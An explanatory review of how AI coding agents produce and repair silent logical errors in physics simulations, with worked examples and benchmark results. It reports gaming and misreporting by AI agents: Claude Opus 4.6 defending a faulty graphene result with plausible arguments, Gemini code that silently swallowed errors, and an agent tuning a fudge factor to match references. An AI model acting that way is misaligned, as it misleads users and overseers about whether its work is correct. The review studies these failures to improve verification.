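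In the niobium task, almost every choice depends on another. The request gives the sizes of the projectile and target in crystal cells, the gap between them in nanometres and the speed in kilometres per second. In the unit system the task requires, LAMMPS measures lengths in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) and speeds in ångströms per picosecond. A niobium cell is 3.3 ångströms wide, so the 1.5-nanometre gap is 15 ångströms, or about 4.5 cells. The speed should be 20 ångströms per picosecond (2 km/s), but models often entered 2,000 (200 km/s). Other scripts got the gap wrong, reversed the arrangement or left the target outside the simulated region.

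The steps also have to come in the right order, which LAMMPS cannot check. The script should let the metal settle at 300 K for 100 picoseconds and then add the impact speed. If it adds the speed first, the projectile crosses the gap in 0.75 picoseconds and hits the target while the metal is still supposed to be settling.

Holbrook and colleagues then gave two Claude Code agents, one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, a tool that checked a script's syntax and ran it for ten steps. Each agent attempted every task once, and five of the six scripts were correct. Opus 4.7 succeeded even on the niobium task, where all ten of its earlier scripts had failed.

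This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about repair, because the agents' first scripts had few errors and needed hardly any changes. The comparison with Opus 4.7's earlier scripts is also uneven. An expert reviewed the agents' scripts by hand, while the earlier ones were judged by automatic criteria, which the researchers acknowledge can miss correct scripts.

The sixth script had valid syntax, ran for ten steps without trouble, and passed all the tool's checks. But Sonnet 4.6 had multiplied by the width of a niobium cell one time too many, which made the whole system 3.3 times too large in each direction. An expert could find the error by looking at a picture of the atoms.

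A number that looks wrong can also be correct. For the aluminium task, the request specified 300 K, but Opus 4.7 gave the atoms starting velocities for 600 K. The expert accepted the script. Atoms that start in a perfect crystal soon convert about half of their kinetic energy into potential energy, so researchers often start at double the temperature they want.

### Silent errors in stronger models

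In molecular dynamics, as with the quantum solvers, stronger models' failures are more often silent errors and less often crashes. Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *MDGYM*, gave agents 200 molecular dynamics problems and let them run and revise their simulations. Runs that finished without an error but gave a wrong answer accounted for 38% of GPT 5.5's failures and 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's, but only 6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 1% of Qwen 3.8 27B's. DeepSeek and Qwen failed more often overall, but usually earlier. Lack of textbook knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause of the wrong answers, since GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each correctly answered 90% of multiple-choice questions about the same problems.

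Late-2026 agents can do very well when the method is already decided. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on 94 individual steps from published materials research. With full instructions on the method, the agents passed between 62.8% and 97.9% of the tasks. Most failures were still scientific errors rather than mistakes in using the software, and the agents missed anomalies in their results that an experienced researcher would have noticed.

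Being able to run the calculation may help an agent find logical errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, passed 97% of the tasks in which it ran the calculation and 77% of those in which it prepared an input for a simulation that needed too much computation to run. The tasks also differed in other ways, so running the calculation may not explain the gap.

### A taxonomy of logical errors

The rod can illustrate the main kinds of logical error. The fourth row is for a steel rod that starts at 300 K.

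| Kind of error | Example | Reported temperature of the right end | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | The program includes the conduction term twice | 310 K | None, unless someone checks the energy balance |
| Coefficient | The conductivity stays at a default value of 1 | 1,300 K | The rod is hot enough to glow |
| Boundary or initial condition | The program omits the incoming heat | 300 K | Heating has no effect |
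| Order of steps | The program reads the temperature after one minute, before the rod has settled | About 306 K | The temperature is still rising |
| Definition of the output | The program prints the average temperature of the rod | 310 K | None |

Two unrelated mistakes give 310 K, so a wrong value on its own may not identify the error.

**Equation.** *False Summit and Silent Drift* describes an equation error that looked like real chemistry. A researcher new to the field used GPT and Claude models to simulate a furnace in which methane deposits graphene on copper. Without guidance from the literature, both assistants chose the wrong expression for how the flowing gas carries methane:

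```
wrong:  ∇·(u Y)
right:  ∇·(ρ u Y)
```

`u` is the velocity of the gas, `ρ` is its density and `Y` is methane's share of its mass. If `Y` is the same everywhere and the flow is steady, the right expression is zero because the flow neither creates nor destroys gas. The wrong one equals `Y` times `∇·u`, the rate at which the gas expands. The gas expanded about fourfold as it heated up, so the solver changed `Y` to compensate. This produced a shortage of methane near the copper, which is also where a chemical reaction would have consumed it. Turning off the reaction exposes the error, because the methane should then be uniform.

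The agent's log may not reveal a logical error. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark for physics research, has a category for subtle errors in formulas or theory, and in some of these cases the logs contained no evidence that the agent knew the relevant physics.

Later in the furnace project, Claude Opus 4.6 inverted a formula for the density of the gas, and in the simulation graphene covered the copper in half a second. A hand calculation gives around 100 seconds, so the simulated growth was about 200 times too fast. The mass balance was still nearly perfect, presumably because the program removed as much methane from the gas as it deposited on the copper. When the researcher questioned the result, the agent defended it with increasingly detailed physical arguments.

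**Boundary or initial condition.** In the same project, GPT set the speed of the gas entering the furnace to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The error remained through 13 further prompts because the check at that stage covered only the shape of the flow, not its speed. The wrong speed is 4.2 times the correct one, the same as the ratio of the furnace temperature (1,273 K) to the inlet temperature (300 K), so the model had probably calculated the volume of the incoming gas as if it were already hot.

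Putting steps in the wrong order can cause either obvious or silent errors. GPT-5.4 often put a LAMMPS command before the one that creates the simulated region, which stopped the script immediately. Adding the projectile's speed too early would not stop the script.

**Definition of the output.** A program can run a correct simulation but report the wrong quantity, as can happen when ignition delay time is misunderstood. Kumar and colleagues tested this separately by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro correct simulation results for 50 problems and asking only for the final quantities. Each model got 28% of the problems wrong.

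The taxonomy leaves out errors in the numerical method, where the equations are right but the program solves them badly. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes an agent that made such an error while working on a cosmology program, spacing grid points evenly when it should have spaced them logarithmically.

The size of an error also affects whether anyone notices it. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, give the example of a molecular dynamics simulation that should use steps of two femtoseconds. Steps of one femtosecond only make it slower, steps of ten make it crash, and steps of three let it finish with wrong results. Park and colleagues say that only reading the script can catch such silent errors, but this seems too pessimistic, since checking the rod's energy balance reveals a silent error using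 only the results and the problem statement.

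## Diagnosing the fault before changing the code

An agent can receive accurate feedback and still make the wrong repair. Suppose a test reports that the right end of the heated rod should be at 320 K, but the program printed 310 K. The program may include the conduction term twice or print the rod's average temperature, two mistakes in the taxonomy that both produce 310 K. An agent that sees only that the rod is too cold might double the incoming heat. The program will then print 320 K and pass the test with either mistake still in it.

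Both versions are still wrong. If the program prints the average, the right end is at 340 K. If it includes the conduction term twice, the doubled heat cancels the error, and the temperatures are correct once the rod has reached a steady state. But if somebody later used the same code to simulate the rod heating up, the rod would warm twice as fast as it should.

A successful repair round takes four steps: noticing that something is wrong, locating the cause, choosing a change and confirming that the change worked. Here the test detected the error, and the agent chose a change without first locating the cause. An agent that got each step right 80% of the time, independently of the other steps, would get all four right in 41% of rounds.

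### Noticing that something is wrong

Without a failing test, the agent has to find errors by checking its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could correct their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled, and sometimes did worse after revising because they replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

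Late-2026 models find some of their own mistakes, but Cuadron and Gupta's comparison showed that they repair far more of them after receiving a message that something has failed.

An agent can also find evidence of a fault and fail to act on it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight areas of science. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular dynamics simulation in LAMMPS. In others, the agent had to identify an unknown, such as the metal ions in a solution.

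The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the agents' logs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and mark which steps depended on each other. In 68% of the logs, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the sample contained 619 tasks and that the 68% includes every task in which this happened at least once. In 53% of the logs, the agent stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief because of contradictory evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in 7%.

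The 68% rate is less serious than it sounds, because the rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a known procedure, which agents also completed most reliably. An agent following a correct procedure can often skip an intermediate result without harm, and it has more chances to do so in a long log. Debugging starts after the procedure has failed, so it is closer to the identification tasks, where the rate was 60%. Claude's labels seem reliable, since they matched people's labels 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 logs. However, none of the tasks was code repair, and all three models are old by late-2026 standards.

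### Explaining a fault away

In the graphene simulation in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, the agent responded to evidence by defending its result. It relied on the Damköhler number, the speed of a reaction divided by the speed at which flow and diffusion supply the reactant. This number is very small in the furnace, so growing graphene should use up hardly any of the methane.

This is a reasonable explanation for a nearly constant amount of methane, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave it for three successive versions of the model, each with different faults. The first left out both the factor that slows growth as graphene covers the copper and the hydrogen that etches graphene away. In the second, the reaction had no effect at the copper's surface, the methane concentration was a fixed number, and the units were inconsistent. The third had the inverted density formula that made growth about 200 times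 too fast.

When the researcher questioned the last version, the agent repeated its argument. Prompted a second time, it gave the same argument in more detail, and the third time it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion. The researcher found the faults only by checking the equations and code by hand.

GPT gave the same explanation elsewhere in the project, when a faulty density formula had reduced growth to almost nothing. A test run with an artificially thick piece of copper exposed that fault. An explanation that fits both growth 200 times too fast and almost no growth is useless for locating a bug. The time needed to cover the copper was much more informative, because the researcher could calculate it from published reaction rates and compare it with the simulation.

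This was one researcher working on one simulation, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way. It is still a good reason not to ask an agent whether its result is physically plausible. It is better to ask which number would be different if its explanation were wrong, and then have it calculate that number.

### Locating the cause

Early experiments suggested that models were better at repairing code than at diagnosing what was wrong with it. Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had models explain what was wrong with a program before repairing it. When they replaced a model's explanation with one from a stronger model or a human programmer, the same model repaired more programs.

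Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found a similar gap in reasoning problems. Models were poor at finding mistakes in a chain of reasoning, even unambiguous ones, but could correct a mistake once the researchers told them where it was. Later models still had trouble locating the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when they were given a correct one (*LLMs cannot spot math errors*, 2025).

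In code, the obvious place to look is the line where the program crashed, but the fault is often somewhere else. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Stop at One Error?*, built a benchmark called DSDBench from data-analysis programs that crash. Of the 741 programs with a single bug, 356 crashed on a different line from the one that contained the bug. This is one of them, shortened and with some variables renamed:

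```python
X = imputer.fit_transform(y)     # the bug: the result belongs in y
X_fit, X_check, y_fit, y_check = train_test_split(X, y)
model.fit(X_fit, y_fit)          # the crash: "Input y contains NaN"
```

The program should predict employment in March 2020 (`y`) from employment in March 2019 (`X`). It uses `imputer` to fill in the missing values in `y` but stores the result in `X`, which overwrites the 2019 figures and leaves the gaps in `y`. The program crashes two lines later, on a line that is itself correct.

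An agent that looks only at the crash might delete the rows where `y` has no value. The program would then run without reporting a problem, but it would be predicting the March 2020 figures from themselves, so its prediction error would be zero.

Yang and colleagues asked models to name both the faulty line and the crashing line without running the code. DeepSeek-V3 was best at finding the faulty line, naming it correctly in 48.3% of the single-bug programs. The best score for the crashing line was 36.2%, by Qwen2.5-72B. When programs contained several bugs, no model found every faulty line in more than 21.4% of them. The low scores for the crashing line matter less in practice, because an agent that runs the program gets that line from Python.

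Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, did better on parts of the task. On a smaller set of programs, DeepSeek-R1 located 49.0% of single faulty lines, hardly more than DeepSeek-V3's 44.8%. But R1 predicted the crashing line in 49.0% of cases, compared with 28.1% for V3, and found every faulty line in 32.5% of the programs with several bugs, compared with 12.5% for V3. The improvement seems to come mainly from following what a program would do when it runs. Both models are nearly two years old, so current models probably score higher.

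A written diagnosis can also improve the next attempt. Yang and colleagues had three models diagnose their own solutions to difficult data-analysis problems and then try again. GPT-4o went from 29.6% correct to 37.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.1% to 38.7% and Qwen2.5-72B from 20.4% to 28.6%. Some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. But the content of the diagnosis also mattered, because the models improved less, or got worse, when the researchers removed the faulty line, the crashing line or the error message from it.

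### Looking inside the running program

An agent that can run the program doesn't have to locate the fault by reading alone. Yuan and colleagues tested whether agents do better with pdb, Python's standard debugger. One version of their agent could only view and rewrite code and run the tests. Another also had the debugger from the start, and a third got it after five rewrites. All of them could read the tests, and each had up to 50 steps and 10 rewrites per task. These are the success rates on SWE-bench-Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects:

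| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

The debugger greatly helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two reasoning models from OpenAI. GPT-4o did slightly worse when it had the debugger from the start, but the drop is within the variation between runs. On a set of short programming exercises, the debugger made no clear difference to most models, probably because inspecting such simple programs as they run reveals little.

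The debugger itself may not be responsible for all of the gain. Without it, most models spent their steps rewriting code, which soon uses up an agent's ten rewrites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the best score without the debugger, also spent many of its steps opening files and listing folders. The debugger may have helped the other models partly by getting them to investigate before changing the code.

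One of the study's smaller examples shows a model using a debugger to test a hypothesis. A shopping-cart program applied discounts incorrectly, and a test expected a total of 10.23. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B corrected the discounts but still failed the test, because the total was 10.225 and Python 3 rounded it to 10.22. Claude 3.7 Sonnet confirmed this cause by evaluating `round(10.225, 2)` in the debugger, then changed the rounding method. The researchers had written the test for Python 2, which has a different rounding rule, so the rounding fault was arguably in the test.

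An agent that has a debugger can still choose not to inspect the program. *TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes inspection compulsory. When a program fails its tests, an instrumentation agent adds print statements that show intermediate values and which branches the program takes. The harness runs this version and passes the output, called an execution trace, to an analysis agent, which identifies a cause and writes a repair plan. A repair agent then changes the original code. If the new version fails, the system records the plan, the code and the error, and the analysis agent reads these records before its next attempt. The system also saves the version that has passed the most tests, so it can go back to that version after a bad repair.

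Adding print statements could itself break a program, so Huang and colleagues tested this by adding them to programs that were already correct. At least 99.3% still passed their tests.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to five repairs, TraceCoder solved 82% of the problems in ClassEval, a benchmark that requires whole Python classes. Ordinary self-debugging with the same model solved 61% and used slightly more tokens in total. Resampling with 15 programs per problem, a number chosen to match TraceCoder's token budget, solved 58%.

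They also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. These results are from BigCodeBench-Complete, a set of realistic single-function tasks:

| Version of TraceCoder | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 89.0% |
| No memory of failed repairs | 86.8% |
| No rollback | 84.6% |
| No memory and no rollback | 84.4% |
| No execution traces | 78.5% |
| No execution traces and no analysis agent | 75.1% |
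| No repair | 53.8% |

Most of the gain came from having a repair loop. Among the additions to the loop, execution traces helped most, adding 10.5 percentage points. The memory added 2.3 points with rollback but only 0.1 without it. It may help mainly when the agent has a good version to return to, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

The benefit depended on the model. On the same problems, Qwen-Plus solved 71.9% with TraceCoder and 71.0% with ordinary self-debugging. The same tests provided the feedback and determined the score, so some repaired programs may contain errors that the tests don't cover. Even with those tests, more than half of Gemini's remaining failures were wrong answers rather than crashes or timeouts.

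### Choosing a change and confirming it

An agent can sometimes repair a program without correctly diagnosing the fault. In a small trial on DSDBench, Yang and colleagues gave Cursor, a coding agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt to fix each single-bug program by changing exactly one line. It repaired 48.9% of them. When the same model had to name the faulty line without running any code, it was right only about 35% of the time.

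With unlimited changes and runs, Cursor repaired nearly all of the programs, often by rewriting large parts of them. That may be acceptable for a short data-analysis script, but in a simulation it can replace equations that somebody has already checked, and running without errors doesn't rule this out. Changing too little is also a mistake, as when the asteroid-mining agent kept adjusting launch dates to fix a unit error.

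Passing a test is also weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, as the rod with doubled heat showed. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model and 4 of 8 with two others, the agent used incorrect reasoning to reach a result that looked right, and the reasoning failed when conditions changed. Rerunning a repaired program under different conditions is therefore a better test than repeating the case that failed.

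The agent should also check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. TraceCoder does this by counting how many tests pass, so a repair that fixes two tests and breaks one counts as progress. Huang and colleagues describe its rollback rule in two ways. In their explanation, the system returns to the best version after any attempt that doesn't improve on it, but in their algorithm, it returns only when an attempt passes fewer tests than both the best version and the previous attempt. It isn't clear which rule produced the results.

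### A diagnosis procedure

These studies suggest a procedure that an agent could follow with the rod that reads 310 K instead of 320 K.

1. **Reproduce the fault.** The agent saves the input and settings, then runs the program again to make sure that it still prints 310. If the simulation is slow, the agent looks for the smallest run that still shows the fault.
2. **Print intermediate values.** The middle of the rod is at 305 K and the right end is at 310 K. If the program were printing the average, these would be 310 K and 320 K, so the agent can rule that out.
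3. **State a hypothesis that could be refuted.** The program may include the conduction term twice, or it may use half the incoming heat. Both would give 305 K and 310 K. But a doubled conduction term would make the first entry of the matrix `K` 4,000 instead of 2,000, while halving the heat would leave it at 2,000. The agent writes this down and then prints the entry.
4. **Change one thing.** If the entry is 4,000, the agent removes the extra conduction term and leaves the heat alone.
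5. **Rerun all the checks.** These include the energy balance and every test that passed before the change, as well as the one that failed.
6. **Roll back if anything worsens.** The agent restores the saved version and records what it tried.

The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | None in these studies, though the other steps depend on it |
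| Print intermediate values | The strongest: execution traces added 10.5 points in TraceCoder, and a debugger helped several models |
| State a hypothesis that could be refuted | Indirect: written diagnoses improved later attempts, but no study required a prediction |
| Change one thing | Weak: it comes mainly from the logs of failed agents, and no study isolated its effect |
| Rerun all the checks | Indirect: Cuadron and Gupta showed that repairs often break working code, but nobody measured how much rerunning the checks helps |
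| Roll back if anything worsens | Some: rollback added 4.5 points in TraceCoder, using a looser rule based on the number of tests passed |

All the measured gains come from ordinary code with tests. No one has tested the whole procedure on a simulation with a silent error.

Putting the procedure in the prompt may not be enough. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around the model for only 1.5%. They concluded that better software can't fix the way agents handle evidence. That conclusion seems too broad for debugging, because they compared only two general-purpose designs, and neither required the agent to diagnose anything. TraceCoder did require a diagnosis, and with it the same Gemini model solved far more problems.

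Another of their experiments gives a better reason for caution. It started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from an earlier successful run. One or two replayed steps helped in tasks with a known procedure, but in the harder identification tasks, agents improved only when the replay took them almost to the end. A few good first steps may likewise not get an agent through a difficult diagnosis, so it is safer to have the harness save each version, run every check and require a written prediction before it accepts a change.

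The rollback step needs an exception for errors that cancel each other. Suppose an earlier repair doubled the heat, so the rod with the extra conduction term now reads 320 K. Removing the extra term is correct but raises the reading to 340 K, so a strict rollback rule would restore the term. If the agent predicted 340 K beforehand, the worse reading supports its hypothesis, and the agent should keep the change and look for the other error.

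Diagnosing a fault before changing the code requires a reliable record of versions. In the graphene project, GPT lost track of its files at the fifteenth prompt of the final stage, and work could not continue until the project had explicit version control.

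## Giving the agent checks drawn from the physics

A physics check is a short piece of code that tests a condition any correct solution must meet, such as the energy balance of the heated rod. It is a partial oracle, so it can give the agent feedback on some silent errors even when nobody knows the right answer.

Agents seldom write these checks unprompted. The agents in *PRBench* rarely compared their results with known limits or tried special cases that have exact solutions, though engineers have done both for decades. *FEM-Bench* (2025) lists equilibrium, symmetry, energy consistency and mesh convergence among the standard checks in computational mechanics.

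### Five checks on a falling object

Suppose the falling object from the first section has a mass `m` of 1 kg and now meets air resistance. The drag force is `c·v²`, with `c` equal to 0.02 kg/m. After a 20-metre drop, a correct program gives a speed of 16.43 metres per second.

**Conservation.** The energy supplied by gravity must equal the object's kinetic energy at the ground plus the energy lost to the air:

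```
m·g·h = ½·m·v² + ∫ c·v² dy
196.2 = 135.1  + 61.1          (joules)
```

As with the rod, this check misses a wrong coefficient if it takes the coefficient from the program. If `c` is wrongly set to 0.2, the object lands at only 7.0 metres per second, but the energy still balances.

Conservation checks can also expose errors that comparison with measurements misses. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, asked agents to build a model of a battery-powered electric motor. One model matched every measurement almost to within the sensor noise, but in one experiment the modeled motor drew 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy.

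In this type of motor, the torque is a constant times the current, and the voltage that the turning motor generates is the same constant times its speed. The agent had fitted two separate constants, using only measurements of current and speed, and its model's battery voltage, resistance and inductance were all about 1.87 times too low. A power balance revealed the error immediately. More measurements of the same kind would not have revealed it, because dividing every voltage, resistance and inductance in the circuit by the same number leaves the current and speed unchanged.

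**Limiting cases.** Without drag, the program should reproduce the simple formula. After a very long fall, drag should balance gravity:

```
c → 0:   v → sqrt(2·g·h)   = 19.81
h → ∞:   v → sqrt(m·g / c) = 22.15
```

Setting `c` to zero removes the drag term, so that test can't find any mistake in it. The long fall can.

A limiting case also exposed a fudge factor in the cosmology program described in *Physics Is All You Need?*. The agent had tuned a coefficient until the output matched the reference values. When the coefficient was zero, errors exceeded 1%, which showed that the coefficient was compensating for a fault in the program's structure rather than representing a physical effect.

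**Bounds.** Drag can only slow the fall, so the speed has to stay within a range:

```
0 ≤ v ≤ sqrt(2·g·h)
```

A program can test this at every step at almost no cost, but any wrong answer within the range will pass, including 7.0.

**Symmetry.** In still air, a ball thrown to the left must slow down exactly as one thrown to the right does:

```
v(t, starting at -v0) = -v(t, starting at v0)
```

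A program that computes horizontal drag as `-c*v**2` works for a ball thrown to the right but makes a ball thrown to the left speed up, because `v**2` is positive in both directions. The correct expression is `-c*v*abs(v)`.

This is an example of metamorphic testing, which checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that one such relation can test any number of inputs without a known answer for any of them. But symmetry checks miss errors that preserve the symmetry, such as a wrong value of `c`. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately transposed a rotation so that it turned objects the wrong way. It passed three general checks of this kind and failed only when the researchers used it to reconstruct a known field.

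**Convergence.** As the time step `Δ` shrinks, the result should settle down at a rate that depends on the numerical method. Three runs are enough to estimate the order of convergence, `p`:

```
p = log2( (v(Δ) - v(Δ/2)) / (v(Δ/2) - v(Δ/4)) )
```

Euler's method, the simplest way of stepping forward in time, should give a `p` close to 1. With steps of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 seconds, it gives 9.569, 9.401 and 9.310 for the object's speed after one second, so `p` is 0.88. Smaller steps bring `p` closer to 1 and the speed closer to its exact value, 9.215. This check tests the numerical method but not the equation, so a program with the wrong `c` would still pass while converging to the wrong speed.

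A program can pass all five checks and still be wrong. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated 3D scenes, describes its checks on scenes that lose energy as necessary but not sufficient. Checks also cover only the cases tested. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) tested material models on a dense sample of deformations and acknowledges that its reported success rates are therefore upper bounds.

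Agents often test their own work with checks that are too general. In 70.3% of the 249 wrong programs that Hamdi and colleagues examined, the agent had relied on generic consistency checks, such as whether a matrix was symmetric, which it can be even when it contains the wrong stiffness.

### The ignition-delay task

Sharma and Raman tested whether an expert's physics checks could guide an agent to a correct program. The program had to calculate hydrogen's ignition delay, as described in the first section, for a mixture that started at 1,300 K and atmospheric pressure. Researchers often define ignition as the moment when the temperature or pressure rises fastest.

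The program could use the Cantera library only to look up properties of the gas. It had to calculate how fast the temperature and the amount of each substance were changing, then update the temperature and amounts in small steps with Euler's method or a Runge–Kutta method, which is more accurate for the same step size.

The five commercial systems, three models and two agents, failed in these ways:

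| System | What stopped the program | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | It requested `int_energies_mass`, which Cantera doesn't have | It used a set of reactions intended for methane |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The temperature fell to −56,199 K | It used the constant-pressure energy equation for a constant volume |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | It tried to open `h2_gri30.yaml`, a file that doesn't exist | It hid later errors from the user |
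| Codex | It requested `enthalpies_mass`, which Cantera doesn't have | None reported separately |
| Claude Code | The temperature became negative | It had the same energy error as Sonnet and a faulty method for adjusting the step size |

The way Gemini's program hid errors is the most worrying for anyone who relies on physics checks. It caught any error that Cantera raised and returned zero for every rate of change. If the temperature became impossible, the simulated values would stop changing and the program would run to the end without reporting an error. Gemini's code would therefore have hidden the kind of Cantera error that exposed Sonnet's fault.

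Sharma and Raman sorted the failures into four classes:

- **Interface hallucinations:** the code uses functions or properties that the library doesn't have.
- **Over-assumption about the process:** the model commits to an assumption about the science that leads to incorrect code.
- **Numerical and physical incoherence:** the calculation becomes unstable or combines quantities that don't belong together.
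- **Configuration fragility:** the program depends on a missing file or an unsuitable default, such as the methane reactions.

Some of the criticism seems unfair. The prompt didn't specify whether the gas was at constant volume or constant pressure, or whether the hydrogen was mixed with air or pure oxygen. Sharma and Raman also fault Claude Code for using only a Runge–Kutta method, although the prompt allowed either method.

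### Mixing up the energy equations

Gas in a rigid container can't expand, so all the heat from the reaction goes into warming it. Gas at constant pressure expands as it warms, which uses some of the energy. The two cases need different equations:

```
constant volume:     ρ · c_v · dT/dt = - Σ u_k · ω_k
constant pressure:   ρ · c_p · dT/dt = - Σ h_k · ω_k
```

`ρ` is the density of the gas, `T` is its temperature, and `ω_k` is the mass of substance `k` that the reactions produce per second in each cubic metre. `u_k` is the internal energy of a kilogram of that substance, and `h_k` is its enthalpy, which also includes the energy needed to make room for the gas. `c_v` and `c_p` are the heat needed to warm a kilogram of the mixture by one degree at constant volume and constant pressure, respectively.

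Sonnet's function was named for constant volume and set the gas to a given density, but it used `h_k` and `c_p` instead of `u_k` and `c_v`. For hot hydrogen and air, `c_v` is about three-quarters of `c_p`. Heat that should warm the gas by 100 degrees therefore warms it by only about 75, apart from a small correction for the difference between `h_k` and `u_k`. The burnt gas ends up too cool, and ignition can come late because the reactions are slower at lower temperatures.

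A unit checker would accept this program, because `u_k` and `h_k` have the same units, as do `c_v` and `c_p`. A conservation check would reject it. In a rigid, insulated container, the total internal energy per kilogram has to stay the same:

```
| Σ Y_k · u_k (now) - Σ Y_k · u_k (start) | ≤ tolerance
```

Here `Y_k` is the mass fraction of substance `k`, its share of the total mass. With the wrong equation, this total falls as the gas burns.

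### What the expert's tests added

Sharma and Raman's own system used two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B for planning and GPT-OSS-20B for writing code. It received the same request, along with tests written by an expert. The code-writing agent produced four candidate programs at a time and discarded those in which it had low confidence. A diagnostic agent then ran the remaining programs and fixed problems such as missing software. A verification agent applied the expert's tests and sent any failure back to the planning agent for another round.

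For a gas reactor like this one, the paper lists five typical tests:

| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Mass fractions | `abs(Σ Y_k - 1) ≤ ε`, with `ε` equal to 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Ideal gas law | `abs(p - ρ·R·T/W) ≤ ε` |
| Bounds | `0 ≤ Y_k ≤ 1`, with positive pressure and density and a temperature within set limits |
| Inert gas | The mass fraction of nitrogen stays the same |
| Dimensions | Enthalpies are in joules per kilogram, and production rates in kilograms per cubic metre per second |

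In the gas law, `p` is the pressure, `R` is the gas constant and `W` is the average molar mass of the mixture.

The system found a correct program after five or six iterations in four of its five runs, and ran out of budget in the fifth. In one run that the paper describes, a test failed because the program had the wrong set of reactions, and the planning agent then corrected it. The final program gave an ignition delay of 11.3 microseconds. Over starting temperatures from 1,300 to 2,400 K, its results differed from an expert program's by an average of 0.0031%.

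This is an impressive result for two fairly small models, but the experiment can't show that the tests produced it. The commercial systems received only the plain request, while the new system also received the tests, four candidates per round and several rounds of repair. The researchers tried the two open models without the tests, but those models couldn't run their code. A fair comparison would give Codex the same tests, or run the new system without them. The experiment also covered only one task.

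The five listed tests might not catch the most interesting error, the one in Sonnet's energy equation, because it doesn't affect the sum of the mass fractions, the gas law or the amount of nitrogen. The paper gives an explicit energy condition only for detonations. None of the five tests checks the definition of ignition delay either, which one of the open models got wrong by defining ignition as a temperature rise of 100 degrees.

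The tolerance on the mass fractions is also impractical. In double precision, the usual format for storing numbers, the closest values to 1 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ below it and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ above it. Both are outside the tolerance, so only a sum of exactly 1 passes. Adding 0.1 ten times in a row gives 0.9999999999999999, which fails. The tolerance is even stricter for the gas law, because double-precision numbers near the pressure of 101,325 pascals are about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ apart.

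Four runs passed, so either the system ran looser tests or the sums happened to be exact. Anyone reusing these tests should choose a tolerance such as 10⁻¹⁰ for the mass fractions and a similar relative tolerance for the gas law.

### Written rules and executable checks

An expert could also tell the agent the rules and let it write the checks. Ning and colleagues compared the two approaches in September 2026 by asking the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to repair failed programs from SciCode, a benchmark of research programming problems.

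In both groups, the agent started with the same programs and the same written rules, including their inputs and tolerances, and could run Python. In one group, it could also call ready-made code that checked its current program against the rules. In one example, a check showed that a wave function was nonzero at the outer boundary, where the problem required it to be zero. The agent changed the code, reran the check and got zero. A program counted as correct if it passed separate tests that the agent never saw.

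The agent attempted each task twice in each group:

| Tasks | Repaired with written rules | Repaired with executable checks as well |
|---|---|---|
| 8 SciCode tasks not used to develop the checks | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| 7 more tasks of the same kind | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| 12 tasks from the original SciCode set | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| 5 tasks used to develop the checks, with different starting programs | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
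| 12 tasks on solving differential equations | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

Across the first two rows, 26 of 30 repairs succeeded with written rules and 29 of 30 with executable checks. Both groups succeeded every time on 11 of these 15 tasks, so the checks could not improve on the written rules there. Of the other four tasks, three had more successes with the checks and one had more with the written rules. If the checks made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen 62.5% of the time.

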